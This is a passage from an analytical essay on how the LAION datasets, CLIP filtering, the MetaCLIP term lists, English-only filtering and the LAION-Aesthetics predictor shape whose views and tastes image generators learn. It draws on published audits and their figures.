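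The result is better evidence of a socially located view than the count of English captions. Someone selling pornography to people who search for "Desi" has a strong reason to use the word in a caption, while a South Asian woman has little reason to label her own photograph with it. The seller's use of the word is therefore far more common in the dataset than in ordinary speech.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether more data dilutes such material. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and took 100,000 captions from each file of both datasets, which gave 3.2 million and 12.8 million. A program called pysentimiento estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted at a particular person or group, or aggressive. They defined a "Hate Content Rate":

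$$\psi=100\times\frac{\text{captions with at least one of the three probabilities above }0.5}{\text{captions sampled}}$$

The rate of such captions was 0.298% in LAION-400M (about 1.2 million captions) and 0.344% in the larger LAION-2B-en (about 8 million). Even the lowest plausible rate for LAION-2B-en is 12% higher than the highest plausible rate for LAION-400M.

The test rules out dilution in this case, but it doesn't show that size caused the increase. Birhane and colleagues point out that LAION had also lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two datasets. They could have separated the causes by recounting only the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score above 0.3. They also suggest that LAION drew on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl for the second dataset.

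The program gave a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants a 90% probability of being hateful, a rating some readers would dispute. With a rate as low as three captions in a thousand, mistakes like this could make up a large share of the captions it counted as hateful. They would distort the comparison between the datasets less if the program made them equally often in both.

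The audit also did not test whether wrong captions average out in training. Schuhmann and colleagues found that a CLIP-type model trained on LAION-2B-en reached 75.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.9% for one trained on LAION-400M with the same amount of computing. A bigger dataset can improve recognition and still contain a higher proportion of hateful captions, which engineers would miss if they measured only recognition.

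### A market or a culture?

Denton and colleagues described ImageNet's view as white, Western and male. In *The Market in the Model*, Salvaggio (2026) puts more weight on commerce. Salvaggio argues that Common Crawl's ranking measures what people link to, but that the makers of image generators used it as a guide to what the world looks like. A model could then represent only whatever had the most links, described in the words that the commercial web had put beside it.

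The sunglasses fit this account well. A test by Schuhmann and colleagues also gives the account some support, though they didn't design the test for this purpose. They trained a model of the same design as OpenAI's smallest CLIP on the same number of pairs, 400 million, but drawn from LAION-400M. Their model identified the makes and models of cars correctly 79.3% of the time, against 59.6% for OpenAI's. It was slightly worse at guessing which country a photograph came from, with 14.8% correct against 17.2%. A dataset full of product listings would produce this pattern. But OpenAI built the country test from a Flickr collection that had also contributed to CLIP's training, so its model had an advantage there.

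The account is weaker on Common Crawl, which ranks sites by links rather than sales and always places Wikipedia near the top. Its staff also manually keep the crawler out of networks of junk pages that the director described as trying to sell "blenders and stuff". The commercial influence seems to come in later, when LAION keeps only images with alt text, because sellers have a reason to write it and most other people don't.

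Suppose a family in Ohio posts a picture of its kitchen without alt text, and the shop in Jaipur posts a picture of a bedspread with a careful English description. LAION's program would skip the kitchen, while the bedspread would have a good chance of getting in if enough sites linked to the shop. Commerce explains this better than nationality, which would give the kitchen the better chance. But if the shop had written only in Hindi, the picture would have stayed out of the English subset that Stable Diffusion used, and only a cultural explanation accounts for that. Salvaggio also accepts that the data leans heavily towards English and the West.

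Sellers also occupy a social position, so this account supports the critics' general claim but changes whose view they should look for. The caption on the sunglasses names what a seller wants a buyer to find. The machine-written captions that current teams prefer would probably drop the shop's name, but the picture would still be one that somebody took to sell sunglasses.

### LAION's defence and the abuse images

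Schuhmann and colleagues warn that "under no circumstance should any models be put into production" using LAION-5B as it stands. They acknowledge that alt text can be search-engine spam and that filtering with CLIP passes on CLIP's biases. They also say that the data "mirrors the broader biases of society", a more modest claim than "almost all websites".

The warning had little force. LAION released the table under a licence that allows commercial use, and one of the project's sponsors was Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The paper cites Stable Diffusion as evidence that the dataset works.

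LAION's case for openness is stronger. OpenAI and Google had not released the data behind CLIP and ALIGN, respectively, so outsiders could not measure what either dataset contained. Birhane and colleagues, among LAION's harshest critics, commended the effort to open up such datasets, though they thought a licence restricted to research would have been safer. After their first audit, LAION improved its tags for offensive images. It tagged most of these images instead of removing them, so that researchers could study them.

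In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse among those LAION-5B links to. LAION had used CLIP to try to filter out illegal content, but the filter missed these images. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organizations. The removal did not change models already trained on the old version. The researchers could find the images because LAION had published the links, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on CLIP's training data.

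### What outsiders can inspect in late 2026

Researchers can still study Common Crawl's archives and the cleaned LAION table. The table holds only image addresses, so it becomes less useful as web pages disappear, but it allows much larger audits than the early ones. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) annotates people throughout that dataset, whereas earlier work had mostly examined samples or captions alone. It also cites two studies, one by Birhane's group, in which moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs increased bias.

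Outsiders know the training data of most current generators only through the makers' descriptions. The reports on JoyAI-Image and SeFi-Image explain their filters in some detail, but readers can't use those explanations to count what the filters removed. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) similarly says that researchers once traced gender and racial biases in small language models to their training text, but that the size and secrecy of newer datasets now make this harder.

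*Seeing like an algorithm* (2024), a note from the digital-policy group Open Future, cited Buschek and Thorp's work as a reason to press for transparency about datasets under the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Companies with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's guidelines count text-to-image models as general-purpose if training took more than about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, so the rule may not cover smaller image generators.

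The Commission's template requires companies to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. A company that had scraped Pinterest and Shopify as heavily as LAION did would probably have to name them. But the template doesn't require companies to publish captions, CLIP scores or the pairs that a filter rejected. Readers therefore couldn't use the resulting summary to count the pairs that scored near a filter's threshold, or to find out which kinds of images the word "Desi" usually accompanies.

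## CLIP's word lists and English-only filtering

LAION kept a picture only if CLIP gave it and its caption a high enough score, so CLIP's training data influenced which pairs entered LAION-5B. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs it trained CLIP on and described only briefly how it collected them. It compiled 500,000 search terms, looked for pairs whose text contained one of them, and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. It aimed to cover "as broad a set of visual concepts as possible".

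Researchers at Meta tried to rebuild the procedure from that description. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains the result, MetaCLIP. The researchers published their list of terms, but it may differ from OpenAI's because they had to estimate some of the cut-offs.

### Where the terms come from

| Source | Terms | Condition for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 86,654 | Every synset |
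| Single words in English Wikipedia | 251,465 | At least 100 occurrences |
| Two-word phrases in English Wikipedia | 100,646 | The words occur together far more often than chance predicts |
| Titles of Wikipedia articles | 61,235 | Enough page views on 26 days sampled from 2018 to 2022 |

WordNet, which also gave ImageNet its categories, supplies about a sixth of the list. Wikipedia supplies the rest.

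The program keeps only English captions and searches each one for listed terms. It drops captions that contain none, which make up about half of the total. Many of these are file names such as "control_14ct". In the Meta team's main experiment, this left 1.6 billion pairs with 5.6 billion matches, or about 3.5 per caption. About 16,000 terms, 3.2% of the list, had more than 20,000 matches each and accounted for about 95% of all matches, while 114,000 terms had none.

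The cap of 20,000 reduces this imbalance. If a term has $n_i$ matches, it selects each of its captions with probability $20{,}000/n_i$, or with certainty if $n_i$ is below the cap. A caption stays if at least one of its terms selects it, so its chance of staying is

$$P=1-\prod_i\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{20{,}000}{n_i}\right)\right)$$

"Photo" had 54 million matches, whereas "Kunta Kinte", the enslaved hero of Alex Haley's novel *Roots*, had 201. A caption whose only listed term is "photo" has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept. The chance rises to 2% if the caption also contains "street", which had about a million matches, and a caption that contains "Kunta Kinte" is always kept. If the cap held exactly, it would reduce the ratio of "photo" matches to "Kunta Kinte" matches from about 270,000 to about 100. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 captions with "photo" remain, but their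 program also keeps "photo" captions selected through rarer terms, so the real number must be higher.

"Balanced" therefore means that common terms dominate rare ones less than before, not that every term has an equal share of the dataset or that people and places are evenly represented. All 201 pictures for "Kunta Kinte" would stay even if every one were a still from the television series.

The cap improves recognition. A small model trained on the 400 million balanced pairs reached 65.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.9% for one trained on all 1.6 billion. ImageNet could be a biased test, since its categories and part of the list both come from WordNet, and 703 of its 998 distinct category names are on the list. But a larger MetaCLIP model also identified 84.7% of the pictures in a test of 196 car models, although the list contains none of their full names.

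Xu and colleagues present the method as "minimizing explicit/implicit priors from humans". It avoids using a trained model as a filter, which makes it easier to inspect than LAION's, but the list still reflects human choices about which words to define and which subjects to write about. The team also tried building a list from the most frequent terms in the captions, but abandoned it because the results seemed worse and the list included poor spelling and writing. They thus chose the vocabulary of an encyclopedia over that of the people who captioned the pictures.

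### Is the list a definition of culture?

Munn and Badri (2025), in *Culture machine*, argue that the list defines what culture is for the model. They sorted Meta's file alphabetically, read through it and counted several kinds of entry:

| Kind of entry | Count |
|---|---|
| Languages | Over 110, with English at nearly two-thirds of the entries they checked |
| History | Over 300 entries with the word "history", and about 4,000 that begin with a year |
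| Ideologies | Democracy 156, colonialism 92, communism 90, socialism 75, feminism 38, capitalism 28, communitarianism 2 |
| Media | 1,585 films, 1,320 television series, 203 video games |

The language figures come from an automatic detector that they ran on only the first 100,000 entries in alphabetical order, about a fifth of the list. This sample isn't random. Sorting normally puts digits before letters, so it probably includes the thousands of entries that begin with a year. Detectors are also unreliable on single words and names, as LAION's 34 million supposedly Luxembourgish captions showed. The sources of the terms are better evidence that English dominates. Most of the terms come from the text of English Wikipedia, so a word that the detector labelled Javanese probably got onto the list because people had used it in English articles.

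Munn and Badri also find that the list favours popular history. The entries that begin with a year are mostly about sport and violence, and "war" and "history" appear together only once, in "History of the Peloponnesian War". That count is misleading, because an encyclopedia article about a war usually has the war's name as its title. But the selection method does explain the popular slant, because entries such as "2002 FIFA World Cup squads" are article titles, which the Meta team chose by page views.

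The counts for ideologies don't show how much training data there is for each one. Feminism's 38 entries could match more captions than democracy's 156. Munn and Badri present the counts as approximate and say they are studying how the model constructs cultural knowledge, not measuring bias.

They mainly argue that a list draws a hard boundary around culture. They borrow the anthropologist Jack Goody's phrase "conceptual prison" and contrast the list with CLIP's numerical space, where concepts are only closer together or farther apart. They also note that the list omits feelings, relationships between people, and oral tradition.

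Words missing from the list can still enter the dataset, because a caption needs only one listed term to be included and brings its other words with it. This is presumably how the model learned the car names. The list has more influence over how many examples of a word remain than over whether it appears at all. Suppose 500 captions mention mohinga, the Burmese fish and noodle soup, and their only other listed term is "soup", which has a million matches. All 500 captions stay if "mohinga" is on the list; otherwise each has a 2% chance of staying, and about ten do.

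Whether "mohinga" gets this protection depends largely on whether the word appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. A list compiled by Burmese cooks would protect different words. The list is therefore a fairly clear example of naming things from a particular social position. However, neither Munn and Badri nor the Meta team measured which rare subjects lose most of their pictures.

### What the English filter costs

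The list applies only to English captions, and that restriction alone removes much of the web. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024) reports that keeping only English pairs reduces WebLI, a Google dataset, from over 10 billion image-text pairs to about 3.4 billion.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested what a model loses from English-only filtering. They trained SigLIP, Google's version of CLIP, on three versions of WebLI: the English pairs alone, pairs in all languages, and the worldwide pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. The translated version is especially useful because it adds pictures from the rest of the world without making the model learn more languages. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and the team trained three models on each version to check that the differences weren't due to chance.

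| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO (finding an image's caption) | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street (household items) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE (objects in six world regions) | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL (concepts that native speakers of five languages chose) | 68.3% | 70.0% |

The English-only models did better on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures are mostly Western, and worse on the four more diverse tests. All six differences are statistically significant. One English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal.

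The English-only filter also hurt recognition most for items from the poorest households, which were already recognized least. Dollar Street, a dataset published by Rojas and colleagues, records each household's income. The English-only model recognized 29.9% of items from the poorest households and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on worldwide data narrowed the gap only to 27.4 points.

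These results help explain how English filtering became normal without anyone intending to favour the West. An engineer who judged models by ImageNet would have seen the filter improve them. Pouget and colleagues compared more than 40 models and found that those with better scores on the Western tests generally scored worse on the diverse ones. They call for an end to pretraining on English-filtered data.

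Training on both kinds of data in turn can reduce the conflict. One model trained on worldwide pairs for the first half of its training and on English pairs for the second. It scored 70.7% on ImageNet and 45.3% on landmarks, slightly better than the English-only models on both, but kept only about a quarter of the improvement on landmarks. Reversing the order gave 68.1% and 48.3%.

The diverse tests also depend on the West more than their pictures suggest. To score Dollar Street, the team matched its topics to ImageNet's categories, which left out nearly 17,000 of the 38,479 photographs. A model could do well on the rest by applying ImageNet's names to more people's belongings. MaRVL is a better check on the categories because native speakers chose both the concepts and the pictures. Training on worldwide data improved MaRVL results for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin, but made little difference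 for Tamil and Swahili.

Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they compare countries, regions and income groups without defining culture. They also found that a test can include many languages while its pictures show little of the world. XM3600 has captions in 36 languages, but tourists probably took most of its pictures of non-Western countries, and 12 of its 100 pictures from the Arab world show cars. The three kinds of model did about equally well on its English and translated captions.

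### Whom the CLIP score removes

Filtering with CLIP can remove most of the non-English image-text pairs from a dataset, even one with no language filter. Hong, Kohno and colleagues examined this in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), using DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of filtering web data. They took 12.8 million pairs from its pool, kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as DataComp's makers had done, and compared the data before and after filtering.

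English captions made up 35.5% of their sample and passed 48% of the time. It follows that English rose to about 57% of what remained and that only about a fifth of the other captions passed. Among the other languages, Western European ones did best. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI had trained CLIP on English. But even among pairs with English captions, those from non-Western websites tended to pass less often, though the difference was smaller and less consistent. Language therefore explains much of the Western advantage but probably not all of it.

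The filter also changed which people appeared. Amazon's face-analysis software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 images. It classified 42% more of these faces as male than female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Older women passed the filter less often than older men, but among children and teenagers, girls passed more often than boys. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups that start with fewer pictures also lose a larger share of them.

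Their results for race don't fit that pattern. They grouped faces by how close CLIP placed them to reference photographs of people who had stated their own race. The white group made up two-thirds of the faces but passed less often than the Latino and Black groups. Only the Asian group had a lower pass rate. The method shows how CLIP groups faces, not how the people pictured would describe themselves, so the results are only weak evidence about whether the pattern holds for race.

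Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than those with other identity words. CLIP may represent these words badly, or the captions may come more often from pages whose text doesn't describe the picture. Birhane and colleagues' findings on the word "Desi" make the second explanation plausible. Hong and colleagues recognize the problem and don't claim that changing only the identity word would change the result. They could test this by rescoring the same pictures with only that word replaced in each caption.

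The evidence that the filter favored commercial sites is clearer. Of the kinds of website the team compared, stock photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category. Many of the individual sites with the highest pass rates were shops or stock photo platforms. Sellers were already well represented among web images with alt text, and LAION's CLIP filter would have increased their share.

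### Lists for other languages

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) later extended Meta's method beyond English, using lists built from Wikipedia in 329 languages and WordNets in 31. Each language has its own list because the same string can mean different things in different languages. For example, "mit" is a university in English but means "with" in German. A program identifies each caption's language and then searches the caption for terms from that language's list.

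One cap would not suit every language, because English has far more captions than most. In English, terms below the cap supplied about 6% of all matches, so the team set each language's cap so that its rarer terms supplied the same share. Suppose a language has only three terms, with 2, 4 and 94 matches. The two rare terms supply 6% of the matches, so the program sets the cap at 4 and keeps about four of the 94 pairs for the common term.

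The 6% figure is an assumption carried over from English. Replacing a single cap with a separate one for each language was supposed to suit other languages, but in a test with a small model it mostly helped English. Accuracy on the English ImageNet rose from 61.1% to 64.7%, while accuracy on a version in 280 languages stayed at 31.5% and other multilingual scores rose only slightly.

English performance can suffer when training includes other languages, an effect that engineers call the "curse of multilinguality". It did in Meta's experiments with a model as large as OpenAI's biggest CLIP, where ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8%. A larger model avoided the loss, but only with more training:

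| Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |

The model in the last row saw as many English pairs as the English-only model, plus 16 billion in other languages. It scored higher on ImageNet, which shows that adding other languages need not reduce performance in English if a company can pay for the extra computing. The team did not try the same amount of extra training on English, so the result doesn't show that this would have helped less.

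Changing the data alone improved recognition of landmarks by 13 points but did not improve recognition of household items. A likely reason is that removing a language filter adds only pictures that somebody has already posted and described. Local websites name a famous cathedral in their captions, but a stove in a poor household has no such name, and its owner has little reason to post a captioned photograph of it in any language.

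A larger model doesn't necessarily help the languages with the least data. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compared the parts of street scenes that multilingual CLIP models selected for the same prompt in English and in another language. The score was the area shared by both selections divided by their combined area. In the smaller model, languages with plenty of data scored 0.114 higher on average than those with little data. In the larger model, the gap was 0.143, as agreement rose for Arabic and Chinese but fell for Basque and Luxembourgish. The measure uses English as its standard, so it would also count a legitimate difference in what a word covers as a failure.

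### Does wider coverage answer the critics?

On the project's web page, *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), Meta FAIR promises "models that understand the actual world" and describes a "no-filter philosophy". But the method drops captions that contain no listed term and limits the number of image-caption pairs for common terms. The page presents the model as understanding the skyscraper Taipei 101 equally as well as the Empire State Building, but reports no comparison of the two. The landmark scores support the narrower claim that the model recognizes many more places than an English-only model.

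Worldwide training answers part of the criticism because it reduces the problem of datasets showing too little of the world outside the West. Pouget and colleagues used translated captions to show that the added pictures matter even when every caption is in English.

MetaCLIP 2 also partly addresses the criticism of categories. Its terms for each of 328 languages besides English come from text written in that language, rather than from a translated English list, so a Burmese word can enter because it appears often in Burmese Wikipedia. Translating captions into English, by contrast, adds their pictures to the dataset but may remove distinctions that English doesn't make.

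But Wikipedia's editors are not a cross-section of any language's speakers, and none of them had a say in how Meta would use their words. The program also has fewer terms to look for in languages with small Wikipedias. Under Harding's theory, it matters whether people can change categories that describe them badly, and adding languages doesn't give them that power. Haraway's objection to "summing and subsuming parts" also applies, though less strongly than to OpenAI's CLIP, because Meta published its method and anyone can check where the terms came from.

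The viewer claim, that everyone would label a picture alike, remains largely untested. These experiments test whether a model gives the expected label, usually an English one, but not whether people in different places would expect the same label.

### From the text encoder to the picture

CLIP can influence generated pictures as a filter that helps determine which images a generator is trained on. Some generators also use its text network as their text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers. The image model receives these numbers instead of the prompt itself. If they are almost the same for "mohinga" and "noodle soup", the image model can hardly produce different pictures of the two, even if its own training data contains excellent photographs of both.

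The first versions of Stable Diffusion, from 2022, used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP without further training. They were also trained on image-text pairs that LAION had filtered with CLIP, so CLIP affected both their training images and how they processed prompts. Stable Diffusion 2 switched to a CLIP-type encoder trained on LAION data, and Stable Diffusion XL combined an encoder of this type with OpenAI's. DALL·E 2 was also built around CLIP's numerical representations of images and text.

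In 2022, Google's Imagen already used a text-only language model, T5, instead of CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, combined T5 with CLIP encoders. More recent models often have no CLIP encoder. Of two models released in 2025, Qwen-Image uses a Qwen model that handles both text and images to encode prompts, and FLUX.2 uses a model from the French company Mistral.

A language model can read longer prompts than CLIP and usually more languages, and nobody chose its training text by matching captions to CLIP's 500,000 terms. But T5, a language model used in place of CLIP, learned from C4, a collection of web pages that was also filtered with a word list. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Dodge and colleagues, which found that C4's list of banned words was more likely to remove text mentioning marginalized identities.

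The size of the encoder's effect on generated images is still uncertain. Pouget and colleagues and the MetaCLIP teams tested recognition, and Hong and colleagues measured what a filter removed, so their results don't show what a generator would draw. A direct test would be to train the same image model twice on the same pictures and captions, once with an English-only CLIP encoder and once with a worldwide one, and compare the two models' images for prompts such as "breakfast in Yangon". Any consistent difference would have to come from the encoder.

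## The LAION-Aesthetics predictor and whose taste it learned

LAION used CLIP scores to check that a caption matched its picture, but those scores don't measure whether the picture is attractive. To find attractive pictures, LAION's founder, a German high school teacher named Christoph Schuhmann, built the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes scoring the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions and releasing the best as a series of overlapping subsets. About 600 million images, a quarter of the total, scored at least 5, and the team behind Stable Diffusion trained its first version on them. Researchers have since also used the predictor to grade generated pictures.

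Most filters that assume image quality is the same for everyone are hard for outsiders to examine. Schuhmann published the LAION-Aesthetics predictor and named the ratings it was trained on, so other people could find out whose taste it learned.

### How ratings became a score

The predictor doesn't work on an image's pixels. It starts from the 768 numbers $f(x)$ that OpenAI's CLIP produces for the image and passes them through five layers of multiplication and addition, which leave a single number. Engineers normally put a nonlinear function between such layers, so that the effect of one number can depend on the others. In a public copy of the program, IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, those functions are switched off. Without them, the five layers amount to one weighted sum:

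$$\text{score}(x)=b+w\cdot\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Training on people's ratings sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weights define one direction in CLIP's numerical space, and an image scores higher the further it lies in that direction. The English phrases in *WaiT for the Signal* serve the same purpose as these weights.

A weighted sum is a crude model of taste. Suppose people dislike motion blur in portraits but like it in pictures of waterfalls. If CLIP represents blur separately from the subject, the predictor has to add or subtract the same amount for blur in both. Some of the nonlinear networks Schuhmann tried predicted the raters' scores slightly better, but he chose the linear version because its ranking of LAION's images looked best "in our subjective view".

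### Who rated the pictures

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze*, traced the predictor's 428,632 training images to three datasets:

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| What they show | Photographs entered in online contests, 2002–2012 | Pictures made by early image generators | Images from LAION-5B, collected for the lettering in them |
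| Raters | Members of dpchallenge.com | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |

Dpchallenge.com is an English-language site for photography contests. Its members judged how well a photograph did within a contest's theme, such as skyscapes, rather than how much they liked it. Murray and colleagues, who compiled AVA, found that photographs in contests on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A model that learns from those scores without the themes could give pictures lower scores for their mood. Murray and colleagues also found that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, so they published the full spread of votes for each one. Schuhmann used only the averages. A photograph that half the voters score 10 and half score 1 averages 5.5, the same as one that everybody finds mediocre.

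Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Buschek and Thorp conclude that "a handful of esoteric nerds" and a 65-year-old engineer in Wisconsin influenced what Midjourney's pictures look like. The engineer is a poor example, because one person can hardly change a score averaged from 200 votes. The top 50 reviewers together wrote about 7.5 million reviews, so they account for at most a seventh of AVA's nearly 54 million ratings.

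The enthusiasts had far more influence than the photographers. In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings, and most images had only one rating. The predictor learned from each image's average rating, so one enthusiast's rating of a generated image counted as much as the combined ratings of 200 photographers. If those 50 people spread their ratings evenly over the images, they determined about 30% of the scores the predictor learned from.

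The dataset's documentation says that its raters were largely WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and that their preferences are not universal. It describes their taste as probably leaning toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". By Haraway's test of saying where knowledge comes from, this is better than anything ImageNet's makers published about their workers, although it relies on inferences about the raters' backgrounds rather than a survey. But an engineer who downloads the predictor gets only a score between about 1 and 10, without this information about whose preferences shaped it.

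Schuhmann also decided how to combine the three datasets. Taylor and colleagues found his explanation in an unlisted YouTube video, which they reached through an old message on LAION's Discord server. In it, he says he included each dataset once because that was best by his "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues describe this as weighting the datasets equally, but including each one once gives AVA's photographs ten times the influence of the logos. Their claim that the predictor reflects the taste of one white Western man is also too strong, because Schuhmann chose between a few versions of a model, all trained on other people's ratings.

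Published counts of the training data disagree. Buschek and Thorp report 15,000 logos and describe 176,000 images as the top-scoring part of a set of 238,000 generated images. Schuhmann's announcement also gives the figures 15,000 and 176,000, but its 176,000 are pairs of an image and a rating. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* likewise lists over 176,000 ratings, along with over 238,000 images. At 1.2 ratings per rated image, those ratings cover about 146,000 images, which matches the count by Taylor and colleagues. Their logo count is also better than Buschek and Thorp's, since the file Schuhmann published in *aesthetic-logo-ratings* has about 26,700 rows.

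LAION soon wanted more ratings. Thoukydidis and hlky, in *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, call the three datasets limited and announce that the Stable Horde, a volunteer network that runs Stable Diffusion, will supply new ratings. This would have added more raters like those who had already rated the generated pictures. Caldas Vianna (2023), in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, asks instead for ratings from people in the Global South and from people who don't use image generators, or even computers.

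### Which captions go with high scores

Taylor and colleagues then tested what kinds of images the predictor scores highly, mostly by examining those rated 6.5 or higher. Researchers often treat 6.5 as the threshold for high quality, and only about 625,000 of LAION's images reach it.

The first test used captions. For each of a list of words about identity, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which shows whether two things occur together more often than chance would predict. For a term $t$ in a caption and a score of at least 6.5, it is

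$$\mathrm{PMI}=\log\frac{P(t\text{ and score}\ge 6.5)}{P(t)\,P(\text{score}\ge 6.5)}=\log\frac{P(\text{score}\ge 6.5\mid t)}{P(\text{score}\ge 6.5)}$$

A PMI of zero means that images with the term in their captions score at least 6.5 as often as average. Captions that mention women had a positive PMI, so their images reached that score more often than average, while images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people reached it less often.

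PMI compares rates, so it doesn't show how many images pass the filter. The audit's comparison group was the 1.2 billion images that score at least 4.5, of which 625,000, or about 1 in 1,900, reach 6.5. If images captioned "woman" reached 6.5 twice as often, their PMI would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but a filter set at 6.5 would still remove all but roughly 1 in 960 of them. Stable Diffusion's first version used a cut-off of 5, for which the audit gives no PMI.

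Taylor and colleagues connect the result to the critic John Berger, who argued that Western painting shows women to flatter a male spectator. His argument may explain the result, but the predictor also gives high scores to portraits in general, and "woman" may simply appear in the captions of portraits more often than "man" does. Scoring portraits of men and women in the same style would help separate the two explanations. Taylor and colleagues report no figures for the raters' sex, so the history of the ratings doesn't settle the question.

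The results for other groups are even harder to interpret. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to reach the top subset, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were less likely to. Captions with terms for Asian and African people were more likely to reach it than those with terms for Europeans. Taylor and colleagues point out that people rarely write "European" or "Caucasian" under a picture of a white person, so the few captions that do are unusual. The word "African" may also appear in captions for pictures without people, such as a sunset or an elephant.

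The top subset also comes from different websites. Most of the largest sources of images scoring at least 4.5 are shops, stock photo agencies and web hosts. Among those scoring at least 6.5, sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px, are much more prominent. CLIP filtering had favoured shops and stock photo sites, so strict aesthetic filtering partly counteracts that effect.

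This also affects what people know about Stable Diffusion's training data. *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* describes a tool that Willison built with Andy Baio in 2022 to search some of that data. The tool covers images that score at least 6, which are only 2% of the 600 million images that Stable Diffusion's makers used. Their sample therefore probably makes the training data look more like an artists' portfolio site than it was.

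### Realism in WikiArt

Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor on 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. Most are by Western artists working between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, so differences in their scores are more informative about style than about culture.

| Group | Works | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 4.9% |
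| Landscapes | 13,358 | 3.8% |
| Illustrations | 1,902 | 0.6% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0% |

About 5% to 6% of Realist, Romantic and Impressionist works scored at least 6.5, compared with 0.5% of Cubist works and 0.1% of Pop Art. Picasso, Warhol and Dalí scored lower than Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two far less famous painters of French street scenes. Of the 384 works by Cortès and Blanchard, 376 reached 6.5. If all 384 count as cityscapes, only 3.9% of the other cityscapes reached that score, about the same as for landscapes. In that case, the predictor's apparent preference for cities comes mostly from its high scores for these two painters, whose styles are very similar.

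Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor gives realistic images higher scores because most of its training images were photographs, and they describe it as closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. A third of the training images were generated, however, and nobody has retrained the predictor without the photographs to see whether it would still score realistic images higher.

### Does the museum audit show an imperial gaze?

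The best-known part of the audit covers 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, all of them of works by Western or Japanese artists. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian work did. Taylor and colleagues use the film scholar E. Ann Kaplan's term "imperial gaze" to say that the predictor scores art by white, Western taste.

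Some of the museum's departments fit that reading better than others:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.41 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
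| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.30 | 0 |

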